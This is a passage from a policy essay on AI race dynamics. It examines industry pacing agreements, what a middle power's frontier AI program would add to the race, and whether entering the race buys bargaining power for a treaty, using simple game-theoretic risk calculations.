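3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, a commitment that does not require it to slow down. Any limits on speed would depend on action by other companies and governments. That is consistent with Anthropic believing that it cannot slow down alone, but a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up its lead could make the same offer.

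Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported pacing. Karpf (2026) was more skeptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help the leader keep its position, so Anthropic has a selfish reason to want one. That does not explain why its rivals agreed, but their support did not commit them to any particular limit.

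Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on the pace of development could also use the talks to protect their profits or keep newcomers out. They could even agree to take less care, as the German carmakers did.

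On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". According to Basu, it sets out four levels of safety checks, some by outside evaluators and independent boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

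Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". As Gan points out, it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Competitors can accept audits without falling far behind, especially if everyone accepts them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would also agree to slow down.

Developers that wanted a common limit on the pace of AI progress would still need a measure of progress they all trusted. If rivals can become more capable in ways the measure misses, a developer that obeys the limit is in much the same position as one that slows down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees of AI developers, says that the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not exist yet.

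### Why nobody has a causal estimate

These episodes cannot show how much an additional developer changes safety investment, because the number of capable rivals, the power of their models, the money at stake and the amount of regulation have all increased together in recent years. A causal estimate would require comparing developers' precautions with and without an extra rival under otherwise identical conditions.

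A developer that tested a model for longer in the summer of 2026 might have been reacting to a rival, to the model's own abilities, to investors or to the government. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. By late July, roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios. The US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to remove them from public access. By early August, the government had reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

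These influences can also hide one another's effects. A company with more money can hire more safety researchers, so its safety spending could rise after a new rival appeared even if the share of its spending that went to safety fell. Ranking developers by their safety practices would not isolate the effect of rivals either, because later entrants are often smaller or further behind, and some work under different laws, any of which could explain a low rank.

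A better study would need records that companies mostly keep private:

- the date on which testers received the final version of each model, and the release dates that the company had planned and then kept or changed
- the staff hours and computing power that went into each safety review
- the share of all computing power that the company spent on safety each month
- the date on which the company first learned of a rival's coming release

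Researchers could use these records to study surprise releases. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, for example, other developers were probably testing models on schedules that did not account for it. If they then shortened testing for models that compete directly with Ergo but not for others, competition would be the most likely cause. A surprise release from a developer closer to the lead would be a stronger test.

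Even then, there would be few cases. If testing periods had a standard deviation of ten days and a new rival shortened them by five days on average, researchers would need about 63 releases before the rival arrived and 63 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Three developers that each released six models a year would take seven years to produce those 126 releases, and many other things would change in that time.

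A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could ask safety staff at AI companies how long they would test a hypothetical model, telling each person at random that their company has two, three or four close rivals. Hill and Stein used a similar method with structural biologists. The answers would describe intentions rather than behavior, but the number of rivals would vary independently of money, capability and regulation. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes could compare those intentions with actual testing times, if companies allowed them to publish the figures.

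## What a middle power's frontier program would add to the race

Governments outside the United States and China are deciding whether to fund their own AI laboratories. A serious attempt to reach the frontier would probably cost at least a hundred times as much as any existing public program.

### A $500 billion plan

The US export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026 also cut off users in allied countries. In response, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) set out what allied democracies would need to build their own frontier models. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that importing AI is too risky if the best systems bring decisive economic and military power and the United States may withhold them at any time.

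The core of the coalition would be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. They would set up and own a company that works like an American AI laboratory, and pay for most of it from public funds. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years and stresses that the figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

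| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, with data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
| Teams and technology of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy supply | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

These items total between $486 billion and $511 billion, and none of them is for safety. Safety research would have to come out of the money for chips and staff, so the plan doesn't set what share of the program's spending would go to safety.

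In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A coalition that started in December 2026 would therefore need about $600 billion. The original estimate of $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of the $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Leicht considers the smaller sum enough because the program would not have to serve billions of customers in its first years.

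Leicht had previously argued against building at all. *Import Imperatives*, which appears to date from before March 2026, calls it "exceedingly unlikely" that middle powers will develop frontier AI and recommends that they import it under long-term, government-backed agreements. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) likewise advised middle powers to compete on putting AI to use.

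Leicht's recommendation changed less than the $500 billion figure suggests. *The Moonshot* still calls access deals and mutual dependence the best option, and says of the project that "none of this will happen". But Leicht now thinks skeptics, including Leicht, dismissed the need for a sovereign program too readily. The earlier essay also recommended a developer somewhat behind the frontier as a fallback if the United States cut off access. *The Moonshot* argues that such a developer would not help then, because the best systems would be essential and hidden from imitators.

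The Substack author guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls the essay the best work on the subject but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing. If only a $500 billion program is worth having and no government will pay for it, smaller efforts look pointless. Smaller efforts may still be useful, such as for training researchers or handling confidential data, but those benefits do not require joining the race.

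### What governments have funded

On December 2, 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes as a historic public-private venture. It is a nonprofit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027.

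EFAI would have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary. About 11,400 chips running continuously would supply that much, and Leicht's plan has roughly 260 times as many. EFAI also intends to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, instead of copying the leaders' methods. A breakthrough could make the difference in chips matter less, but Leicht expects a laboratory with far more computing power would probably find a better method first.

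Switzerland already has a public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center, CSCS, released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. CSCS (2026) describes Apertus as one of the world's largest fully open language models. Anyone can inspect its training data and code. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for the model to compete.

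The table compares these programs with Leicht's proposal. It also includes Current AI, an organization founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that is raising money for a public alternative to commercial AI. Current AI's first chatbot runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The Swiss budget figure is from EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

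| Program | Money | Best model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Over €1 billion at the start | None yet |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' shared budget, plus computing time and outside funding | Apertus 1.5, behind its main rivals |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion sought over five years | No model of its own, uses Apertus |
| Leicht's coalition | $500 billion over four years, unfunded | None |

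Other public money goes to companies or infrastructure. Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm (Liu, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, 2026). In July 2026, the European Union invited bids for seven large computing centers (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026). In November, Stanciuc relayed a report that Brussels was considering a €50 billion investment fund (*EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, 2026). Even if the whole fund went to one laboratory, it would cover only about a tenth of Leicht's estimate.

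### Whether the program reaches the frontier

None of the funded programs is likely to make the leading developers speed up. In Gan's main example, a fourth developer two years behind three tied leaders would win the prize only about 5% of the time. Each leader would gain about 2.75% from moving a month faster, the same as it would without the fourth developer. With a program that far behind, the issue is mainly public spending, although any model it publishes could still be misused.

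Leicht's program might eventually be different, but that may come too late to affect the race. Leicht expects a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centers open, and a frontier model about two years after launch if things go well. In Gan's example, three racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. If that period began when the coalition signed its agreement, it would end before the program caught up.

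European officials also think time is short. On November 30, an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Between 5 and 14 of those months will remain when EFAI opens in the spring.

A program could affect the leaders before it caught up if they expected it to succeed. But Leicht's plan depends on American chips, and Leicht hopes that the United States would tolerate a European project it expected to fail. If Washington objected, the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. A program that looked strong enough to put much pressure on the leaders would therefore risk losing its chip supply.

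### Where the chips and staff come from

In his interview with Reed, Leicht doubted that 3 million suitable chips were for sale. The program would have to outbid other customers or buy out their contracts, so at first it would take computing power from existing developers.

We can use Gan's formulas to compare a program that takes chips from existing developers with one that brings additional chips. Suppose three developers each lose a quarter of their chips to an equal newcomer and keep half of their remaining computing power in capability research. They would finish the dangerous period in 19.7 months instead of 18. If each developer adds its own danger, the newcomer would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. A newcomer that brought the same number of additional chips would raise it to 84%.

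Taking chips from rivals therefore looks slightly safer in this model, but only because it does not slow safety research. Safety researchers in the model learn at a rate that depends on their share of computing power rather than the total, so losing a quarter of the chips has no effect on them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms that divide a fixed pool of resources shift part of it from safety to speed. Which result applies depends on whether safety research is limited by chips or by time and ideas. If it needs both, a program that competes for existing chips could both slow the leaders and weaken their safety work.

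Leicht's budget for the program covers seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other employees. By design, most of the technical staff would come from frontier laboratories. They would bring their former employers' methods with them, which Leicht describes as a form of somewhat legal industrial espionage. Hiring them would weaken the leading developers and help the program catch up.

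The effect on safety would depend on who the program hired. Hiring capability researchers away from the leaders to work on safety would slow the leaders down and increase total safety work. If the program instead hired safety researchers to help build its own models, the leaders would lose people who are hard to replace. Leicht's plan calls for people who know how to build frontier models, so it would mostly add to the effort spent on capability.

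### One consortium or several national efforts

A coalition of countries adds fewer competitors than its members would separately. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, calls for a multinational partnership because mid-sized economies cannot overcome the American lead in computing power on their own. Liu also favors coalitions but thinks self-reliance in AI is unachievable, and would instead build coalitions around members' strengths in the supply chain.

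The high cost of a frontier program makes cooperation attractive, but it also limits how many competitors cooperation can prevent, because fewer countries could reach the frontier alone. If three countries split Leicht's budget equally, each would have about $167 billion, far less than Leicht considers necessary to reach the frontier. If none of the three could have reached it alone, a consortium would add one competitor to the race. It would reduce the number of competitors only if at least two of the national programs could have reached the frontier.

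A consortium could also break up. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members chips or investment to leave, and suggests that members commit money and staff they cannot take back. This would hold the consortium together, but would also make it harder for a member to withdraw if it thought the program had become dangerous.

Countries could instead attract an existing developer. Leicht discussed this option in "Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?", a March 2026 essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Moving a laboratory to another country, or investing in it where it is, would add no competitor. The host country might also gain some authority over the developer's safety practices. But the United States could resist such a move for the same reasons it might resist a new program.

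### Whether it publishes its models

A program that published its models could weaken the leaders' reason to race by making a lead less valuable. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht describes a follower that releases open models about four months behind the leaders. American companies would then have only about four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Leicht worries that the United States would never accept this, partly because terrorists and hostile states could use the models too.

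In Gan's model, the effect on speed depends on which part of the leaders' value such releases reduce. If open models halved only the value of the future prize, the three developers' hurdle for accepting a month's delay would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8%, and the leaders would slow down. If they halved only the value of the existing businesses, the hurdle would rise to about 10.8%, because the leaders would have less to lose in a catastrophe. If they halved both, the hurdle would not change.

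A follower would probably reduce the value of existing products first, because it can copy them. It would lower the value of winning only if the leaders expected it to keep up during the most important advances. A public program that publishes models a few months after the leaders could therefore speed up the race, even if its founders wanted to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

Publishing research findings would also have a limited effect if only the new public program did it, because the leaders could use its discoveries and keep their own secret. Gan finds that complete openness slows development to the pace of a common rule, but this result holds only if every developer publishes its findings at once.

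Published safety research could help more. In one of Gan's calculations, all three developers learn about safety 25% faster. They respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 66%. Nobody knows how much such an improvement would cost. But a public laboratory could try to achieve it without building a competing frontier model, if it could do useful safety research on weaker systems or through access to other developers' models.

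### Adding a careful developer or slowing an existing one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer to the race can improve welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

The earlier invented example, in which firms divide their budgets between speed and safety, shows how much the entrant's caution matters. With three equal firms, each spends 40% on speed, and the winner's system is safe 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when a public program enters with a new budget of the same size and commits to a fixed split.

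| Program's spending on speed | Each firm's spending on speed | Chance that the program wins | Chance that the winner's system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40% | – | 60% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 61% |
| 20% | 42% | 14% | 61% |
| 30% | 42% | 19% | 60% |
| 43%, like the firms | 43% | 25% | 57% |

A careful program raises the chance of a safe system by about one percentage point, and only if it spends less than about 31% of its budget on speed. The gain is small because the program is either too slow to win often or too hasty to be much safer than the firms. A program with three times a firm's budget that spent 10% of it on speed would do better, raising that chance to 64%.

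The three firms become slightly hastier in every case, because even a careful newcomer is one more rival. If one of the three existing firms instead committed to spending only 10% on speed, the other two would cut their spending on speed from 40% to 36%. The winner's system would then be safe 67% of the time. Unlike adding a careful firm, slowing an existing one removes a hasty competitor and relieves the pressure on the others.

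Gan examines what happens when one of three existing developers slows to the pace a common rule would set, devoting only 0.06% of its computing power to capability research. The other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that would result if the rule bound all three. When the first developer slows only to a 10% share, the other two cut theirs only to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe is 68%.

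Most of the improvement comes directly from the developer that slows down. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only 4 of the 18 percentage points. A new developer cannot produce the larger part of this gain, because it was not adding any risk before it joined. A fourth developer at the 0.06% pace would finish more than four years after the others and win less than 1% of the time, so the probability of catastrophe would stay at about 75%.

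Gan's result is therefore discouraging about restraint by one developer, and more discouraging about the entry of a careful new one. But it leaves out some ways a public program could influence other developers. A program that built a competitive model under strict precautions would show that a developer can take those precautions and still compete, and governments could then require them of everyone. Anthropic's early safety policy may have had a similar effect on its rivals. The program's model would have to be good enough for its example to influence others, so the program would still face the problem of reaching the frontier.

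### Keeping the program cautious after paying for it

A government has more to lose than a company's investors, because a catastrophe would kill its citizens and destroy its economy. Leicht adds that a public program would not have to compete for consumers or impress investors, at least at first. State involvement could also improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found developers may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help.

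But public ownership does not make a program careful. The same paper notes that a US government commission called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to" AGI. A state may consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, especially if it expects the winner to dominate it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that has fallen behind is most likely to deploy a dangerous system when it holds this view.

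Leicht's argument for the program rests on this fear, so the governments most willing to fund it may also be the least willing to wait. In Polborn's model, too, adding a competitor has a small benefit, but that benefit disappears if the newcomer values winning a fifth more than the others.

The more a government has spent on a frontier program, the stronger its reason to finish, even if it ignores sunk costs, because less remains to be spent. Suppose a frontier model would be worth $600 billion to the coalition and cost $500 billion to build. Before starting, the coalition would give up the plan if it expected more than $100 billion of harm. After spending $400 billion, it would need only $100 billion more to finish, so it would stop only if it expected more than $500 billion of harm.

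Politics could add to this pressure. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that a government which has funded a failing program will want to wait another year or two, because admitting failure would hurt it. Leicht is concerned about wasted money, but the same reluctance could keep a dangerous program going. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht also says a program that fails to produce a frontier model is not worth having. If officials agree, they will find it hard to accept a safety delay that leaves the program behind.

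A credible commitment would have to restrict the government later, when it had the most reason to abandon caution. The members could cap the share of computing power used for capability research, or require each member's consent before the program trained a more powerful model. Outside evaluators could check that the program complied. Under Leicht's plan, senior officials would tell the program which government demands were non-negotiable, but they would also warn governments that came "too close to impeding progress". Those officials therefore could not act as independent safety inspectors.

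Switzerland's program offers little evidence on whether such commitments would last. UChicago Harris describes Switzerland as advancing an approach similar to the economists' safety-first project, and Apertus has remained open since its launch. But Apertus's developers are too far from the frontier to have to choose between caution and winning.

### Three possible programs

Rough calculations with Gan's formulas show how a distant program, an equal racer and a careful consortium would differ. The calculations assume that each frontier developer adds its own danger, newcomers bring their own chips and the starting probability is 75%. A careful developer devotes 10% of its computing power to capability research.

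| Case | Frontier developers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 3 | 75% |
| One program far behind | 3 | About 75% |
| One program that races like the leaders | 4 | About 83% |
| Three national programs that race like the leaders | 6 | About 90% |
| One careful consortium instead of those three | 4 | About 80% |
| No program, but one existing developer becomes careful | 3 | 68% |

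The distant program has almost no effect because it neither threatens the leaders nor builds systems as powerful as theirs. Its value depends on its other benefits and on what it publishes. EFAI, as funded in December 2026, belongs in this row.

In this version of the model, an equal racer adds another dangerous system, which raises the overall risk even though the leaders slow down slightly. The increase is smaller if the starting risk is lower. If the risk starts at 25%, a fourth racer would raise it to at most 32%. If all developers shared a single danger, as in Polborn's model, an equal racer could lower the risk slightly, provided that it did not value winning more than the others.

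The careful consortium is safer than three national programs that race but more dangerous than no program at all, so its safety benefit depends on what its members would otherwise have done. In late 2026, they were funding research laboratories, computing centers and companies that trailed the leaders by a wide margin. A consortium that reached the frontier would therefore mostly have added a developer to the race.

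## Whether entering the race buys bargaining power for a treaty

A government might fund a frontier program in order to bargain it away. On this view, the United States and China will decide whether to slow AI down, and they will listen mainly to countries that could spoil an agreement by racing. The argument has four premises:

1. The countries able to race will set the terms of any treaty.
2. A frontier program would make a middle power one of those countries.
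3. The middle power could credibly offer to stop if the others accepted limits.
4. A better chance of a treaty, or better terms, would outweigh the danger that the program adds in the meantime.

No prominent author seems to have defended the whole argument in print, though some support parts of it. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) says that policy made in the places that develop AI has "outsized leverage over the entire world". Brookings expects that the countries that build the leading models and control the computing power will shape the terms on which others take part in the world economy. Neither recommends that a middle power enter the race for the sake of a treaty.

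### Who sets the terms

Draft treaties partly support the first premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt work toward AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. The council could later admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development", but the proposal favors a small council so that fewer parties have to approve each change.

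Middle powers can start an agreement without the two leading states, but they have not yet started one that limits how fast anyone develops AI. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits.

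However, a country that makes an essential machine or material for chips already has leverage over AI development, even without a frontier model. A strict treaty would also need the cooperation of countries far behind the frontier, possibly including some that have never raced, because more countries can exceed a lower limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues suggest banning any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many.

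The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows that countries capable of developing a weapon can change a treaty's terms. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes how this happened. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed all parties access to civilian nuclear technology.

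The non-nuclear countries therefore won some concessions without building weapons. But they won much less on restraint by the leading powers, which matters most for an AI treaty. The NPT commits the nuclear powers to give up their weapons eventually but sets no date, and more than half a century later they still have them. A middle power that wants the United States and China to slow down would be asking for the kind of concession that the non-nuclear countries did not get.

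### What a threat to enter can earn

Stafford and Trager also model a case in which a threat to race earns concessions. Two states do research on AI. Each discovery brings some benefit, but trying out new systems can cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will bring a decisive breakthrough. The leader can offer the laggard a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the two race from then on.

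Both sides can gain from this. The laggard receives technology without paying for the research, and the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. Having only one state try out new systems also reduces the number of accidents.

Whether the bargain works depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one numerical example with a lot at stake, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it has little to fear. When losing the race would do much less harm, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap. If small discoveries bring little benefit, a distant laggard gives up on its own and receives nothing.

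Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. A leader that pays but does not share pulls further ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then stops paying. A laggard that expects this will reject the deal. Sharing technology preserves the laggard's ability to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe found a similar middle range by studying how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used their capacity to build nuclear weapons to extract concessions. A state with too little capacity cannot believably threaten to build a weapon, while one with too much cannot believably promise to stop. Volpe argues that a state has the most bargaining power around the point where it can produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

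The closest equivalent for AI is probably a country that has the chips and staff to train a frontier model but has not yet trained one. The programs governments had funded by late 2026 fall well short of that. A program on the scale of Leicht's coalition would reach this position on its way to the frontier, so its best time to bargain might be before it trains its first frontier model. A government that wanted only leverage could build the data centers without going on to train a frontier model. That would still be very expensive, and the United States could refuse to sell the chips.

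The concession in Stafford and Trager's model also does not support this argument, because the leader makes it in return for the laggard staying out, then continues alone toward the breakthrough. If the laggard had entered the race only to get this deal, the deal would remove the danger its entry had added but would not change the leader's research. That might satisfy a government that mainly fears losing access to the best AI systems, but not one that wants a slower race.

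Entry can also earn a country recognized status. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. China first tested a bomb in 1964, so it could join the treaty in 1992 and keep its weapons. India, which first tested in 1974, could have joined only by giving up the option of a bomb. Recognizing China did not end the competition among the nuclear-armed states.

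The cut-off date shows that negotiators can refuse to reward late entrants. They have good reason to, because if one country receives concessions for stopping a program, others may start programs to get the same. An AI treaty could likewise grant special rights only to countries that were at the frontier by a certain date. If governments knew the date in advance, some might hurry to meet it, but a program that needed two years to catch up could easily be too late.

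### Whether the offer to stop is credible

A government that has stopped its program still has the chips, the staff and the knowledge, so other countries will wonder whether it has stopped. Inspectors could watch the chips, and in some cases a government would gain nothing by cheating even without inspections. In a version of Stafford and Trager's model where the laggard can do research in secret, it has no reason to cheat if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are very likely or very harmful. But a government with a sovereign program would be most likely to bargain when a breakthrough looked close, which is also when cheating is most tempting.

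The other side has to keep its promises too. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, then the third-largest arsenal in the world. In return, it received fuel for its power plants, help with dismantling the weapons, and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Ukraine obtained these terms even though it could not readily have used the weapons, because Moscow still held the launch codes. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Having given up the weapons, Ukraine could no longer threaten to keep them if the others broke their word.

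A country that dismantled its frontier program would be in the same position. One that only paused would keep its leverage, but the other parties would then have to guard against a sudden restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how hard that would be for two countries that agree to pause. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets much of its knowledge from the leader's advances. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which is how long the leader has to notice and respond.

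This period gets shorter while the pause lasts, because both countries keep adding computing power. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. To keep cheating unattractive, monitoring has to become faster and more expensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out any agreement.

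The pause is also harder to sustain between countries that are more evenly matched. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan models only two countries, but the same reasoning applies to a sovereign program that enters the race. As the program approaches the frontier, its offer to stop becomes more valuable but harder to verify.

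A program that stayed outside a treaty could also cause the treaty to collapse. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when signatories would want to leave an agreement that caps the size of training runs. In the scenario Finke finds most representative, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the limit. The signatories would want time to respond, so Finke recommends letting a country leave after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. A potential entrant therefore has leverage, since the others need its signature, but a program meant to force a treaty could instead give the signatories a reason to abandon one.

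### Why restraint is harder with more parties

A developer that enters the race to push for a treaty also becomes one more party that has to comply with it. Suppose *n* competitors share a steady gain equally as long as they all hold back. If one cheats, it takes the whole gain until the others find out, after which everyone races and nobody gains anything.

Patience, *δ*, is the value today of receiving 1 at the moment when the others can respond. Holding back gives each competitor 1/*n* of the total value of the gain, while cheating gives it the part that arrives before anyone responds, which is 1 − *δ*. Restraint therefore lasts only if

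*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table also expresses this as the longest time cheating can go unnoticed before it becomes worthwhile, assuming competitors value next year's gains at 90% of this year's.

| Competitors | Patience needed | Longest time to detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years |

These periods are far too long for AI, because the game assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the others respond. If a secret lead could become permanent, a few months might be too long. More generally, when there are more parties, each has a smaller share to lose by cheating and more to take from the rest, so inspectors have to work faster.

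Countries can also decline to sign. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. An example with invented numbers shows why such terms are difficult to write. Suppose that a country loses 10 by holding back, but every country, including itself, gains 6. One country holding back alone would lose 4 overall. If two countries sign a treaty to hold back, each gains 2, and neither wants to leave because the treaty would then collapse. A third country would gain 8 by joining them but 12 by staying out, so it stays out.

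The two members could pay the third country to join. Its restraint would be worth 6 to each of them, or 12 in total, and it would accept any payment above 4. Advocates of entry have this kind of bargaining power in mind. But if the third country had never started racing, the other two would have enjoyed the same benefit without paying. Compared with that case, the payment leaves the third country better off and the other two worse off, without making anyone safer.

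Trade rules can achieve the same result without rewarding entry. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and nearly every country eventually joined. Scher and colleagues would similarly restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not sign. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. A treaty therefore has to include or stop every country that could race, and each successful entrant makes this harder.

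How quickly competitors learn about cheating may matter more than their number. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* finds a limit for two firms that can immediately see each other stop, and the same limit holds for any number of firms. If one firm stops there, the rest can see it and stop in turn, because the last firm still running would also prefer to stop. If monitoring is slow, even two firms may never stop.

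In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, rational firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring does not always help in the moderate case, because it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

The trust model has only two firms, but a simple extension shows how a newcomer could undermine restraint. Suppose a developer will stop only if it is at least 80% sure that all its rivals would stop too, and it gives each of them an independent 90% chance of doing so. With two rivals, it is 81% sure, so it stops. Adding a third lowers this to 73%, so it keeps going. The newcomer could therefore end restraint among the others even if it too intended to stop, unless it could prove its intention.

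Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, shows how a threat to race can protect an agreement. Two firms agree to keep to the pace of safety research, and each will race forever if the other breaks away. The threat works whenever each firm does better under the agreement than in a race, provided the disaster risk is not so high that racing would be a bad response.

When firms can hide new capabilities, a firm that cheats keeps the lead it builds before discovery, because both firms race at full speed afterward. A long delay in discovery can therefore make pacing fail, and the longest delay it can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. In the earlier example, where pacing is possible once the hazard reaches 0.5, a hazard of 0.6 allows only a short delay. A hazard of 0.9 allows a delay about seven times as long, assuming a constant hazard and a discount rate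 of 3. Above 1, pacing can survive any delay. A country that wants leaders to slow down could therefore help by making hidden capabilities visible sooner, for instance by paying for inspectors, which does not require a frontier model.

An advocate of entry could reply that a new racer makes racing less attractive for everyone and so makes the leaders more willing to sign. The formulas in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard* model of racing companies allow a rough test. With three developers, each gains about 1.11 times the value of its existing business under a common rule that binds them all, compared with racing. With four, the gain falls to about 1.07 times because, although racing becomes less attractive, each developer also expects a smaller share of the prize under the rule. If the newcomer gave up its claim to the prize as part of the deal, each of the others would gain about 1.27 times the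 value of its existing business. Entry could therefore make the leaders somewhat keener on a treaty, but only if the newcomer asked for little in return.

### Leverage without a frontier model

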